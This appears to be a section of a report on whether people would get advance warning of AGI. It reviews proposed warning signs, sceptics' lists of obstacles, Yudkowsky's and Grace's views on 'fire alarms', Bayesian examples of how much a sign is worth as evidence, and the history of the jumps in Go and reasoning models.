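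Etzioni agreed and proposed a stricter test. He would give the program the full SAT, the American university entrance exam, including the essay, before any chat about films or the weather. He thought GPT-3 was nowhere near capable of it. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 in mathematics, without the essay, which few people took by then.

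### What counts as solving a problem

Critics of current AI think systems passed the benchmarks without gaining the ability the benchmarks were meant to measure. Its defenders look at the same facts and think the critics keep changing the criteria once systems meet them.

Marcus has made the first complaint for years. In his 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall", which he quoted in Fortune (2025), he argued that the measures that had improved with scale did not capture "genuine comprehension". He reassessed that article in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, where he granted "obvious and immense progress" but said that he had been writing about obstacles to general intelligence, and that these were still there.

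He had good evidence for the distinction in 2018. When asked a question about a paragraph, neural networks at that time could find the answer in it about 75% of the time. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to each paragraph, for example about a fictional victory in a different football game, which a person who understood the paragraph would have ignored. Average accuracy across sixteen systems dropped to 36%.

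That experiment also suggests a way to settle such disputes. If a system passes a test, someone can write new questions that require the same ability but can't be answered with the shortcut. If the score drops sharply, the system had learned the shortcut. If the score holds up, or recovers within a few years as it did on WinoGrande, it is hard to explain what "genuine comprehension" would add. The critic may still be right that something is missing, but should be able to describe a task that would reveal it.

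Some of Marcus's own examples now count against him. In 2018 he listed questions that anyone can answer without training, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried such questions with deep learning, and he took them as a sign that AI needed "entirely different sorts of tools" as well. Language models now answer them easily without any special tool. He also invented the word "schmister", for a sister aged between 10 and 21, to show that people could learn a concept from a definition and deep learning could not, but language models can now do this too.

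Critics are sometimes right to move the goalposts, which weakens the defenders' complaint. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people were right to conclude that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence. The strength of the complaint depends on whether the critic names the new goal before or after somebody reaches the old one.

### Marcus in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson woke to the news that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's models, had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. At dinner the night before, someone had asked him whether that was still several years off, and he had answered that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can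 check every step.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it had much to do with AGI. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people spent years writing. Biology, business and robotics have nothing like either. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue, describing it as brute force that would not generalise.

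His point about checking is sound, and it fits the gap between clean and messy work in Epoch AI's tests. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people use Claude models for programming, office work and research. A better version of the objection would be that the models are general but their most spectacular results come from fields where a computer can check the answers.

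Marcus was less certain a few weeks earlier, when OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system behind them could be a real step towards AGI or could have "no generality whatsoever", and that outsiders couldn't tell which. OpenAI had not disclosed the system's design, training or failure rate. Without that information, even an expert can't tell whether an old obstacle has been overcome or worked around.

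Marcus also credits much of the recent progress to the approach he has long argued for, neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules like those in ordinary computer programs. In April 2026, he wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scale, and called this "massive vindication". In a later post on X, he said the field had gone a long way towards the first of four goals he set out in 2020, and might already have reached AGI if it had pursued all four.

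Whether he was right depends on how one reads his prediction. He was right, and earlier than most, if he meant that a neural network alone would not be enough and that systems would need to run code and call exact tools. The table lists "added tools" in five of its eleven rows. But if he meant that researchers would have to build symbols and rules into how the system reasons, that hasn't happened. The network itself determines when to write a program, writes it, and reads the result. Developers gave an existing kind of model access to existing kinds of software and trained it to use them, which is mostly engineering. Under either reading, developers did not take long to add what was missing once they wanted to.

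In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) still thinks that current AI is too unreliable for many uses and poor at following instructions. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a February 2026 podcast, Russell also still thought AGI was several major breakthroughs away and said scaling had only let the industry pretend that the limits weren't there.

### Which lists people remember

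Counting the obstacles overcome on these three lists doesn't show that sceptics are usually wrong, because the lists may not be representative. They are well known partly because people have argued about them ever since. People who expect AGI soon remember the failed lists, and the polyester salad makes a better story than the opacity of neural networks, which Marcus got right. Nobody has taken a random sample of the obstacles researchers named in 2018 and checked what became of them.

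Sceptics have the opposite problem, because a new list of obstacles leaves out whatever AI has learned to do since the last one. Suppose somebody lists ten problems, six are solved, and a second list carries over the remaining four and adds two new ones. Every item on each list was unsolved when the list was written, so the two look equally discouraging however much has changed between them. Bouchard's six problems are a list of this kind. All six were still open in 2025, but we can infer little from that about how fast earlier problems had been solved.

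Obstacles that have persisted do deserve extra weight. Four of Bouchard's six obstacles have clear predecessors in Marcus's paper from nearly eight years earlier: data efficiency, generalisation, reliability and hierarchical structure. A problem that remains after a thousandfold increase in computing power is more likely to need a new idea than one first noticed last year. But a problem may also stay on the list because its name is so broad that some part of it will always be unsolved. "Reliability", for example, covered mistaking a toy turtle for a rifle in 2018 and covers misreading the results of an experiment in 2026.

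These lists of obstacles are weak evidence that AGI is far away, and only somewhat better evidence that it is near. Their writers were good at identifying what the AI of their time could not do, but much worse at predicting what it would take to change that. For example, Marcus and Russell both expected common sense to require new methods, but scaling up existing methods was enough.

### Would a fallen canary leave "ample time"?

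Etzioni concluded that if one of the warning signs on his list appeared, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. He agreed with Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, that worrying about evil AI before then was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, replied to the article almost paragraph by paragraph. He mostly liked Etzioni's canaries, and agreed that human-level AI would be close once an AI could formulate its own learning problems or do the whole of a doctor's job. But he argued that this would leave little time to prepare, so Etzioni could not use the same milestones as proof that there would be plenty. Preparing might take many years, so it had to begin before the milestones were reached. He compared waiting for them to refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic had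 begun to spread.

The argument is a sound objection to relying on any late milestone for warning. The more of AGI's components an ability requires, the more reliably it signals AGI, but the less notice it gives. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Cremer and Whittlestone later proposed a method for finding earlier milestones.

Russell accepted that breakthroughs were still missing, but this did not reassure him. He told getAbstract that they "can happen overnight", and gave the example of Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. It then took almost twelve years to build and test a bomb, so in that case there was warning of the capability even though the idea came suddenly.

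Neither Etzioni nor Kokotajlo foresaw how the canaries would turn out. Machines had passed the conversational one by 2023 on almost any reading of Etzioni's article, and more than three years later most definitions of AGI were still unmet. It had already given more than a year's notice, but few people treated it as an alarm, because by the time machines could hold a good conversation, doing so no longer seemed to require general intelligence. Driving also turned out to be partly separable from the rest of intelligence.

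Kokotajlo's warning matters most for the canary that Etzioni found most interesting, which is AI setting up learning problems. This involves deciding what to learn, gathering and labeling the data, and defining what counts as an error. In 2020 Kokotajlo thought AI probably wouldn't do this impressively within ten years. By late 2026 a coding agent could carry out most of the steps once a person had given it an aim, though models were still weak at judging which questions were worth asking. If models become good at that too, AI could start to speed up the research that leads to AGI, and there might be little time left before AGI arrives.

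There is also no agreed date from which to count a year's warning. Waymo's cars have carried the public since 2020 and still need remote help from people. A government that had waited for human-level driving, or for an AI that could do all of a doctor's work, before preparing would still have been waiting in September 2026, when OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived.

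## What counts as a warning sign, and would people accept it?

We would have a year's warning of a capability jump only if outsiders could see some result a year ahead and enough people understood what it meant. People can see such a result without recognizing it as a warning. Etzioni proposed passing for a person in conversation as one warning sign, and machines could do it by 2023, but few people treated it as an alarm.

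A warning sign is an observable result that is much more likely if a capability jump is near than if it is not. Its value depends on its detection rate, which is how often the sign has already appeared when a jump is less than a year away, and its false alarm rate, which is how often it has appeared when no jump is that close. People who say we would see a jump coming are claiming that the detection rate is high, though they seldom estimate it.

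### What it means to see no sign

Suppose the chance of a jump within a year is 10%. If a jump is that close, there is a 90% chance that a certain warning sign has already appeared. If not, there is still a 30% chance, because a benchmark score, for example, can rise for reasons that don't lead to a jump.

Out of 1,000 situations like this, a jump would be less than a year away in 100, and 90 of those would show the sign. So would 270 of the other 900. The sign would therefore appear in 360 situations, 90 of them with a jump less than a year away, so seeing it raises the estimated chance of a jump within a year from 10% to 25%. Of the 640 situations without the sign, only 10 would have a jump less than a year away, so not seeing it lowers the estimate to about 1.6%.

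How reassuring the second result is depends on the detection rate. If only half of all jumps give a sign, 50 of the 100 situations before a jump show nothing, and the chance of a jump after seeing no sign is 50 in 680, or about 7%. The table keeps the false alarm rate at 30% and changes only the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Chance of a jump if the sign has appeared | Chance of a jump if it has not |
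|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 21% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 16% | 7.4% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the sign is equally likely whether or not a jump follows, so it doesn't help predict one. A government whose threshold for preparing is a 5% risk could stop preparing in the first row but not in the third. If it thought detection rates of 90% and 50% were equally likely, it should use the average, 70%, which puts the risk only just below its threshold.

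Watching more signs helps only modestly. Take two independent signs, each with a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 30%. If neither has appeared, the chance of a jump is 5.4%, compared with 7.4% when watching only one sign. But two signs also produce more false alarms, so seeing at least one raises the chance only to 14%. If both signs would fail for the same reason, such as a company keeping its results secret, the second adds almost nothing.

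If not seeing a sign lowers the estimate, seeing it has to raise the estimate, because the two results, weighted by their chances, must average to the original figure. In the first example, there is a 36% chance of seeing the sign, which raises the estimate to 25%, and a 64% chance of not seeing it, which lowers the estimate to 1.6%. Adding 36% of 25% to 64% of 1.6% gives the original 10%.

The two changes can be very unequal, though. Bouchard (2025) used chess as an example in the discussion under her Effective Altruism Forum post, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*. If computers couldn't play chess competently, that would be strong evidence that AGI was not close. But Deep Blue could play it in 1996, and AGI did not follow. Suppose, for illustration, that good chess programs exist in every world where AGI is close and in 80% of worlds where it isn't. Seeing a chess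 program then raises a 10% estimate that AGI is close to only 12%, while seeing none lowers it to zero.

So testing for an ability that AGI requires is more useful for ruling AGI out than for predicting it. This holds only if AGI actually requires the ability. If developers can make up for a missing ability with notes or other software, its absence is much weaker evidence against AGI than an inability to play chess would be.

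### Choosing signs in advance

After a jump in AI capabilities, people can easily find something that looks like a warning sign. Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a three-step method for choosing warning signs beforehand.

First, researchers ask experts for milestones on the way to some event. They should ask machine learning researchers about the limitations of the methods they use every day, not about what AGI requires, which is outside their expertise. They should ask psychologists which human capacities machines lack. Overcoming each limitation then becomes a milestone.

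Second, the experts draw a diagram of how the milestones depend on one another. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. They can draw separate diagrams and combine them through discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.

Third, they look for canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks that block the way to something important. In an example about election interference, the target is cheaper and more effective manipulation of voters by automated accounts. If poor conversational ability were holding those accounts back, an advance in recognising people's emotions from text might be a canary.

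Cremer and Whittlestone also tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. That is close to this report's definition of AGI. They took their milestones from Cremer's interviews with 25 experts and found three candidate canaries.

| Canary | What it means | What it should make possible |
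|---|---|---|
| Representations that allow variable binding and disentanglement | Separating a situation into its parts, and attaching symbols to them that can stand for different things | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory |
| Flexible memory | Storing, recognising and reusing knowledge in new tasks | Continual learning, learning from changing data, revising old interpretations |
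| Positing unobservables | Using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes |

They drew this diagram without a group of experts and called it "far from definitive". The method is supposed to get its value from experts arguing over the arrows, so the three canaries are an illustration rather than a finding. They also recommended a low threshold for naming canaries, because missing an important development would be worse than wasting some effort on monitoring. That is sensible, but it produces more false alarms, and each one makes people less willing to respond to the next.

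Timing is a more serious difficulty. The method assumes some delay between a canary and what follows, but Cremer and Whittlestone admitted that in some cases a canary "could lead to very rapid progress on subsequent milestones". A claim of a year's notice depends on the length of that delay, and the arrows in their diagrams show only the order of events. They suggested that later diagrams include estimates of the delays. But they chose canaries because many other milestones depend on them, and when an advance removes the main obstacle to ten other abilities, many laboratories will exploit it at once.

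### Did progress follow the diagram?

Cremer and Whittlestone wrote that people could judge the method's accuracy only by using it and tracking its predictions. Nearly six years later, some of the arrows look right, but none has been cleanly tested.

Variable binding is the canary whose arrival is hardest to date. It is close to what Marcus's small networks lacked in 1997, when they could repeat even numbers but not odd ones. Grammar and mathematical reasoning, which should depend on it, have since arrived. If they do depend on it, large networks must have learned some form of variable binding. But because it is a property of a network's internal workings, most people would have inferred it only from the grammar and the mathematics, so it would have given them no advance notice of either.

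The evidence on flexible memory is mixed. In line with the diagram, better memory helped models cope with unfamiliar environments that give little feedback, another ability that Cremer and Whittlestone placed after flexible memory. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with OpenAI's own memory features than with notes alone. Models also began to learn from repeated play of a board game once they became better at using notes. But the diagram also shows reasoning by analogy as dependent on flexible memory, and GPT-5 did well at on-the-spot reasoning despite scoring zero for long-term memory storage.

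One could defend the arrow by counting the text in a model's context window as flexible memory. Then the canary had appeared by 2020, when GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its input, and it would have given several years' notice, since continual learning was still unsolved six years later. If flexible memory means lasting storage, the canary has barely appeared and would have given no notice, because several abilities arrived first.

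Positing unobservables, another proposed canary, has the same problem. Models can work out the hidden rules of a puzzle game and write fluently about people's intentions, but researchers disagree about how closely this matches what the interviewees meant. A usable canary would need a test and a pass mark, both set before anyone knew the result. Etzioni's canaries, such as self-driving cars, were easier to check, because anyone can see whether a car has a driver.

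### The smoke-filled room

Even a well-chosen sign is of little use if people don't act on it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that they won't, citing a 1968 experiment. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

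Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless. Each person stays calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only other people staying calm. Most fire alarms are false, so he thinks that visible smoke is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm. But everyone hears an alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

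He allowed that there might be signs before AGI arrives, but argued that they are "always going to be arguable" and that no event short of a working AGI will make everyone agree that the time to act has come.

Experts, including inventors, misjudge how close they are to a breakthrough. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he supervised the first one. Yudkowsky thinks that not seeing how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. Outsiders are in a worse position, because progress depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts aren't among them.

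In other words, expert doubt is weak evidence that a technology is far off. Suppose experts call a technology decades away 95% of the time when no jump is near, and 80% of the time when one is. Hearing them say so should then lower an estimated 10% chance that a jump is near to only 8.6%.

The cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Yudkowsky picked them because the inventors were wrong, and he did not count inventors who judged their progress correctly. Fermi also put the chance of success at 10%, the starting figure in the example above, and that was high enough to justify preparing. Yudkowsky also accepts that people with access to the leading project may sometimes predict a development one or two years ahead, though others would have no way to know whom to believe.

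Another reason is that the first impressive feats AI achieves will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. For example, Deep Blue's victory mostly showed that chess was easier than people had thought. This selection effect makes almost any milestone more likely to be a false alarm than it seemed beforehand. It also gives sceptics a respectable reason to dismiss each milestone once AI reaches it. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was a more meaningful sign because its methods were more general, but he accepted that nobody could prove it.

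Yudkowsky also described a panel of well-known AI researchers who mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other said scores on Winograd schemas, then at 50% to 60%, would not reach 80% or 90%. Yudkowsky concluded that people who had no such predictions ready had no real model behind their confidence about the next few decades.

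The Winograd forecast held up better than he implied. A system scored about 70% within months, which made the forecast look shaky, but language models were still near that level in 2019, after the two years were up. GPT-3 scored well above 80% the next year. So the expert was right about the two years, but even a correct forecast of this kind left little time before the feat arrived.

### Do people need an alarm?

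Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and forecasting, agreed with Yudkowsky that no clear sign will come before AGI but thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to the panel. To name the least impressive impossible thing, the researchers had to search through many candidates and decide whether "very confident" meant 90% or 99%. They had little to gain from answering and would look foolish if they were wrong. Demis Hassabis was in the audience and could have set DeepMind to work on whatever they named. Mowshowitz thought we should hope to see experts stop to think and answer tentatively.

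He also denied that a long-term forecast has to produce short-term ones. Someone might think that machine learning will master many more tasks but that AGI needs a different kind of thought. On that view, a surprising success shows mainly that the task was easier than expected. This position is coherent and resembles Bouchard's on chess. But anyone who holds it has to accept that the next two years of results can do little to confirm or refute it, so they can't treat those results as reassurance.

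Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, disagreed with Yudkowsky about fire alarms, pointing out that people often ignore real ones (Grace, 2021). In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily when someone in a vest told them to go.

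Grace thinks fire alarms work mainly in other ways, none of which requires everyone to agree that there is a fire. They wake people who are asleep. They give a nervous person a reason to leave other than their own judgement. In schools and large institutions, they mean that somebody in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays. The noise also makes staying unpleasant.

She accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to act, but not that it paralyses them until an alarm sounds. Usually a few people worry first and look into the risk, and then others join them. For example, a small number of scientists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the argument grew until researchers met at Asilomar to discuss the risks. Similarly, a small group's concern about the ozone layer led to a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found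 strong support for the theory that certain chemicals were destroying it. Several countries then banned some uses of those chemicals.

Events since 2017 partly support both views. Yudkowsky expected people to remain about as uncertain as they were then until shortly before AGI arrived, but concern has grown greatly, as Grace's account would predict. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer on AI risk, notes that some people saw the release of ChatGPT as a partial alarm because public awareness and work on AI safety increased afterwards. It also notes that AI has reached the indicators people once proposed, yet most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. When OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, researchers could not agree on what the term meant.

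Concern that builds gradually may also lead to action too late. The treaty to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals came in 1987, eleven years after the Academy's report. If people need several years of argument before they act, a year's notice will not be enough, even when the early evidence is good.

People may also get used to the warning signs as they accumulate. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in issue 480 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that it was "rapidly going from remarkable to unremarkable" for computers to extend human knowledge. He compared this with image recognition, which had stopped surprising people a few years earlier. A result that would have seemed like a warning in 2017 may seem ordinary by the time it matters.

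Grace's most useful point is that people build fire alarms. They decide how much smoke will set off the siren, and make the rule that everybody must leave, well before any fire, when being cautious doesn't make them look scared. A person can do something similar by saying in advance, "I'm not worried now, but I'll leave if the alarm goes off." A government or company could likewise decide in advance which AI result to watch for, what threshold would count as a warning, and how it would respond. This would not make the sign more accurate, but people would not have to agree on its meaning under pressure.

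### What would change a sceptic's mind?

In the December 2025 discussion, Bouchard named six kinds of evidence that would help persuade her she was wrong about near-term AGI, and gave each a weight out of five. The last column of the table gives a weakness of each as a year-ahead warning.

| Evidence | Weight | Weakness as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable uses of AI that justify current investment | 3 | Businesses may take years to profit from a new ability |
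| Significant progress on fundamental problems such as generalisation and continual learning | 5 | People disagree about what is significant |
| Cars that drive themselves with no human help and no artificially easy conditions | 4 | Driving can lag behind other abilities |
| Profitable and impressive new uses of humanoid robots | 4 | AGI could do cognitive work without a body |
| AI that independently produces new, correct ideas in science or other fields | 5 | This may be part of the jump itself |
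| An agent that learns StarCraft II to an above-average standard without imitating people, and with no more experience than AlphaStar had | 3 | Somebody has to run the experiment |

She deserves credit for making the list, since few people on either side have done so. But she chose the items as evidence about AGI, not as early warnings, and several could easily happen after a jump. For example, an AI system might do most office work before any company made money from humanoid robots.

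People could not agree even on which of the listed signs had already appeared. One commenter replied that AI had already achieved the first five "to substantial degrees" and was unsure about StarCraft. Bouchard answered that "substantial degrees" was subjective, and that without this qualifier most of the claims were plainly false. For example, Waymo says openly that people help its cars. On profit, she said that companies selling chips or AI models might do well, but she wanted to see their customers profit from using them. The two were judging the same list in the same week, and their disagreement is close to what Yudkowsky predicted.

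Different starting points make such disagreements worse. Bouchard put the chance of AGI within a decade at "much less than" 0.05%. Suppose someone starts at 0.05% and sees a sign that is three times as likely if AGI is near, as in the first example. Their estimate rises only to 0.15%, while the estimate of someone who started at 10% rises to 25%. To bring the sceptic up to 10%, the evidence would have to be more than 200 times as likely if AGI is near. Both people could be reasoning correctly and still disagree because they started with different estimates.

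Another reader asked whether she would bet on her view, which might have shown how firmly she held it. She was willing in principle but worried about whether the bet would be legal and whether the loser would pay. A third reader pointed out that a 2% chance of the judge making a mistake matters more than the event itself to someone who thinks the event has less than a 1% chance of happening.

The philosopher Richard Y. Chappell objected that the practical question was whether the chance of imminent AGI is high enough to justify precautions, not whether AGI is in fact imminent. A burst bubble would not show that the precautions had been unreasonable, just as a candidate's win does not show that a forecaster was wrong to give them a 40% chance. On this view, people only have to agree that a sign makes the risk high enough to justify preparing, even if they disagree about whether it means AGI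 is coming.

Bouchard replied that nobody yet knows enough about how AGI would work to prepare usefully, and that preparation will be far more valuable once they do. This is a reasonable argument for waiting, but it depends on people being able to tell when to start preparing and still having enough time left. Yudkowsky wrote his essay against this kind of plan, and complained that its supporters never said what event they were waiting for.

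### When only the finished feat counts

A commenter asked Bouchard whether a score of, say, 40% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would be evidence that AI might make real contributions to mathematics within six or seven years. The benchmark is a set of 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a problem can take an expert weeks, and GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%. By December 2025 the record was about 18%.

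He suggested several reasons she might say no. She might think the problems didn't require creativity, or suspect that models had trained on the answers. She might want a score nearer 90%. Or she might expect the current way of training to stop working before it produced anything original.

Her main answer was that test scores had misled people before. Language models had scored above 100 on IQ tests for years without being able to do most of what people with such scores can do. GPT-4 did well on many written exams in 2023, but she knew of no notable new idea from a language model since, despite perhaps a billion regular users. Chess showed that machines can solve some problems without the creativity that people need to solve them.

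The commenter replied that these tests differed in construct validity, meaning how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Mathematicians had designed the Tier 4 problems to resemble parts of their own research, whereas nobody designed IQ tests to resemble a job. Mathematics also suits this sort of test unusually well, because much of the work is proving precisely stated claims. So the failure of other tests to predict real work was only weak evidence that this one would fail. *Against credulous AI hype*, a later post on the same forum, complains more generally that researchers have never validated most benchmarks. The lack of validation is a good reason to check what a benchmark measures, but it doesn't show that the benchmark measures nothing.

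Bouchard later offered translation as a counterexample, because language models had mastered its building blocks while demand for human translators was still growing. This is a good reason to be careful about predicting employment from test scores, but it doesn't show that the scores failed to predict ability. A model can translate well while people keep hiring translators for other reasons.

The commenter who raised construct validity also objected that Bouchard's argument would work against any evidence that AI was approaching an ability, short of AI actually using it. This objection applies well beyond mathematics. One can always say that success at a similar task doesn't guarantee success at the real one, but someone who therefore gives such successes no weight has made advance warning impossible. In terms of the earlier example, they treat every partial result as equally likely whether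 or not the feat is near. Even if evidence builds for years, their estimate stays at its starting point until the feat happens, then goes straight to 100%.

Bouchard replied that this objection was itself too general, because one could raise it against anyone who rejected any piece of evidence. She was right that rejecting one benchmark doesn't commit her to rejecting them all, but the way to show this is to name a result short of an important new proof that she would count as evidence. The commenter had asked her whether there could be a test that didn't simply require such a proof, but on which progress would still be decent evidence that one was coming, and if so, how it would differ from Tier 4.

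She did not describe one. She said she had never made a forecast about mathematics, and that success there might matter only to mathematics, much as the AlphaFold program mattered to the study of proteins. She would think AGI might be near if an AI system behaved like a playful, curious toddler or cat. That counts as a sign short of AGI, and it fits her view that general learning matters more than expert knowledge. But it has no clear threshold, and people are unlikely to agree on whether a program is playful, since they already disagree about whether cars drive themselves.

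The commenter was too cautious as well. He expected models to master Tier 4 in about five years and to make their first real contributions to mathematics in six to nine. He had also asked Bouchard how far a score of 80% by June 2027 would change her mind. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported 88% on a revised version of Tier 4 about a year before that date, and AI systems were helping to prove famous conjectures before the end of 2026. Bouchard had not said beforehand what such a score would mean, so she did not have to change her position when it came.

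## How much notice did earlier jumps give?

We can check how much notice earlier jumps gave, because we know when each one arrived and what people could have seen beforehand. Nobody could yet check who was right in this way when Bouchard and her critics argued about FrontierMath in December 2025.

How much notice a jump gave depends on which sign we count from. The idea behind a jump may be in print for years while hardly anyone knows it matters. A partial result, in which a system achieves a weaker version of the feat, comes later and is harder to dismiss. The developer then gets the full result in private, and the public hears about it later. For Go, reasoning models and research mathematics, we can date most of these steps and compare them with forecasts made at the time.

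### Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, which has around 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces, but nobody had found a good rule for judging a Go position. From 2006 the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search instead. They played out thousands of partly random games from the current position and favoured the moves that won most often. This brought them to the level of strong amateurs, well below the top professionals.

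Researchers had tried neural networks on Go since 1994, with modest success. A small network in 2008 could predict an expert's next move 34.6% of the time but played badly. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, December 2014) describes a much larger network, with 12 layers, trained on 160,000 games between people. It predicted the expert's move 55% of the time. Without looking ahead, it beat an older program, GNU Go, in 97% of games and roughly matched a program that searched two million positions per move. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, December 2014) reports an independently developed network that predicted 44% of expert moves and also beat GNU Go consistently.

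A careful reader could have seen that more progress was coming. In Maddison and colleagues' tests, a small three-layer network won only 3.4% of its games against GNU Go, so size and depth clearly helped. Their largest networks did almost as well on new positions as on those they had trained on, which suggested that even larger ones would do better. A version with search added beat the plain network in 87% of games. Two of the four researchers worked at DeepMind, which Google had bought earlier that year. But the best search programs still won almost nine in ten games against the plain network when they had enough computing time.

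In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil in a private match. Silver and Hassabis announced the result in *AlphaGo* on 27 January 2016. That March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Counting from the December 2014 papers, outsiders had 13 months' notice of the announcement and 15 months' of the win over Lee.

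Experts disagreed about when a program would beat top Go players. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed that machines needed about ten more years to win without a handicap, though he said he didn't like making predictions. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, recalls that in early 2015 Michael Bowling, who had built a nearly unbeatable poker program, thought it would take five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in playing strength and predicted 2015, one year too early. About a year before the announcement, experts on game-playing AI also broadly agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

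Brundage, writing just before the Lee Sedol match, argued that computing power explained much of the apparent jump. Go programs have Elo ratings, like chess players. If one player is rated *d* points higher than another, that player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means about three wins in four, and a lead of 800 means about 99 in 100. In DeepMind's own tests, changing only the hardware moved AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. The largest version had 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors.

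Earlier Go programs had far less computing power than DeepMind's. At one event in November 2014, they ran on laptops with two processor cores, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while one or two people built Facebook's rival program, which gained two or three amateur ranks within a few months.

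Brundage concluded that AlphaGo hadn't obviously departed from the trend once hardware, data and effort were accounted for. Later work showed that methods also mattered a great deal. In October 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Zero, ran on one machine with four specialised chips and won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

Even so, his argument helps explain why the forecasts differed. Someone who asked in early 2015 what the new networks could do with a hundred times the hardware would have expected a jump, while someone who extrapolated from the record of small teams' programs would not. But predicting when the jump would come also required knowing that Google was about to pay for the hardware.

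### Reasoning models

The idea behind reasoning models became public in January 2022, when Google researchers described chain-of-thought prompting. They showed a language model a few questions with worked solutions, and the model then wrote out its own working for new questions. On grade-school math word problems, this raised the score of Google's largest model from 18% to 57%. Writing out the working helps because the model does a limited amount of computation for each word, and it can build on the steps it has already written.

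Two months later, researchers at Stanford and Google published a method called STaR. They had a model write out its working, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and trained the model on those. Today's reasoning models are trained with related methods.

OpenAI published a strong partial result in May 2023. People marked about 800,000 steps in solutions to maths problems, and OpenAI used the marks to train a second model to grade each step of a solution, a method called process supervision. When the system wrote many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the best grade, it solved 78% of a sample of competition problems.

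There were also hints about what OpenAI was building. In July 2023 Noam Brown, known for AI that beat professionals at poker, announced that he was joining the company to look for a general version of the methods that let game programs think before they move. He asked what people would pay for a slow, expensive computation that produced a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That November, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery linked to a project called Q*, which could solve some grade-school maths problems. In July 2024 Reuters described an OpenAI reasoning project called Strawberry. The company released its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September that year.

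Someone who followed all this could have inferred that OpenAI was teaching models to reason and letting them use more computing power on each answer. It was much harder to infer how well this would work. Grade-school maths didn't sound impressive in November 2023, because GPT-4 had already scored 92% on a standard set of such problems in March. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 12% on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, while o1 averaged 74%. Little public information beforehand pointed to a rise of that size.

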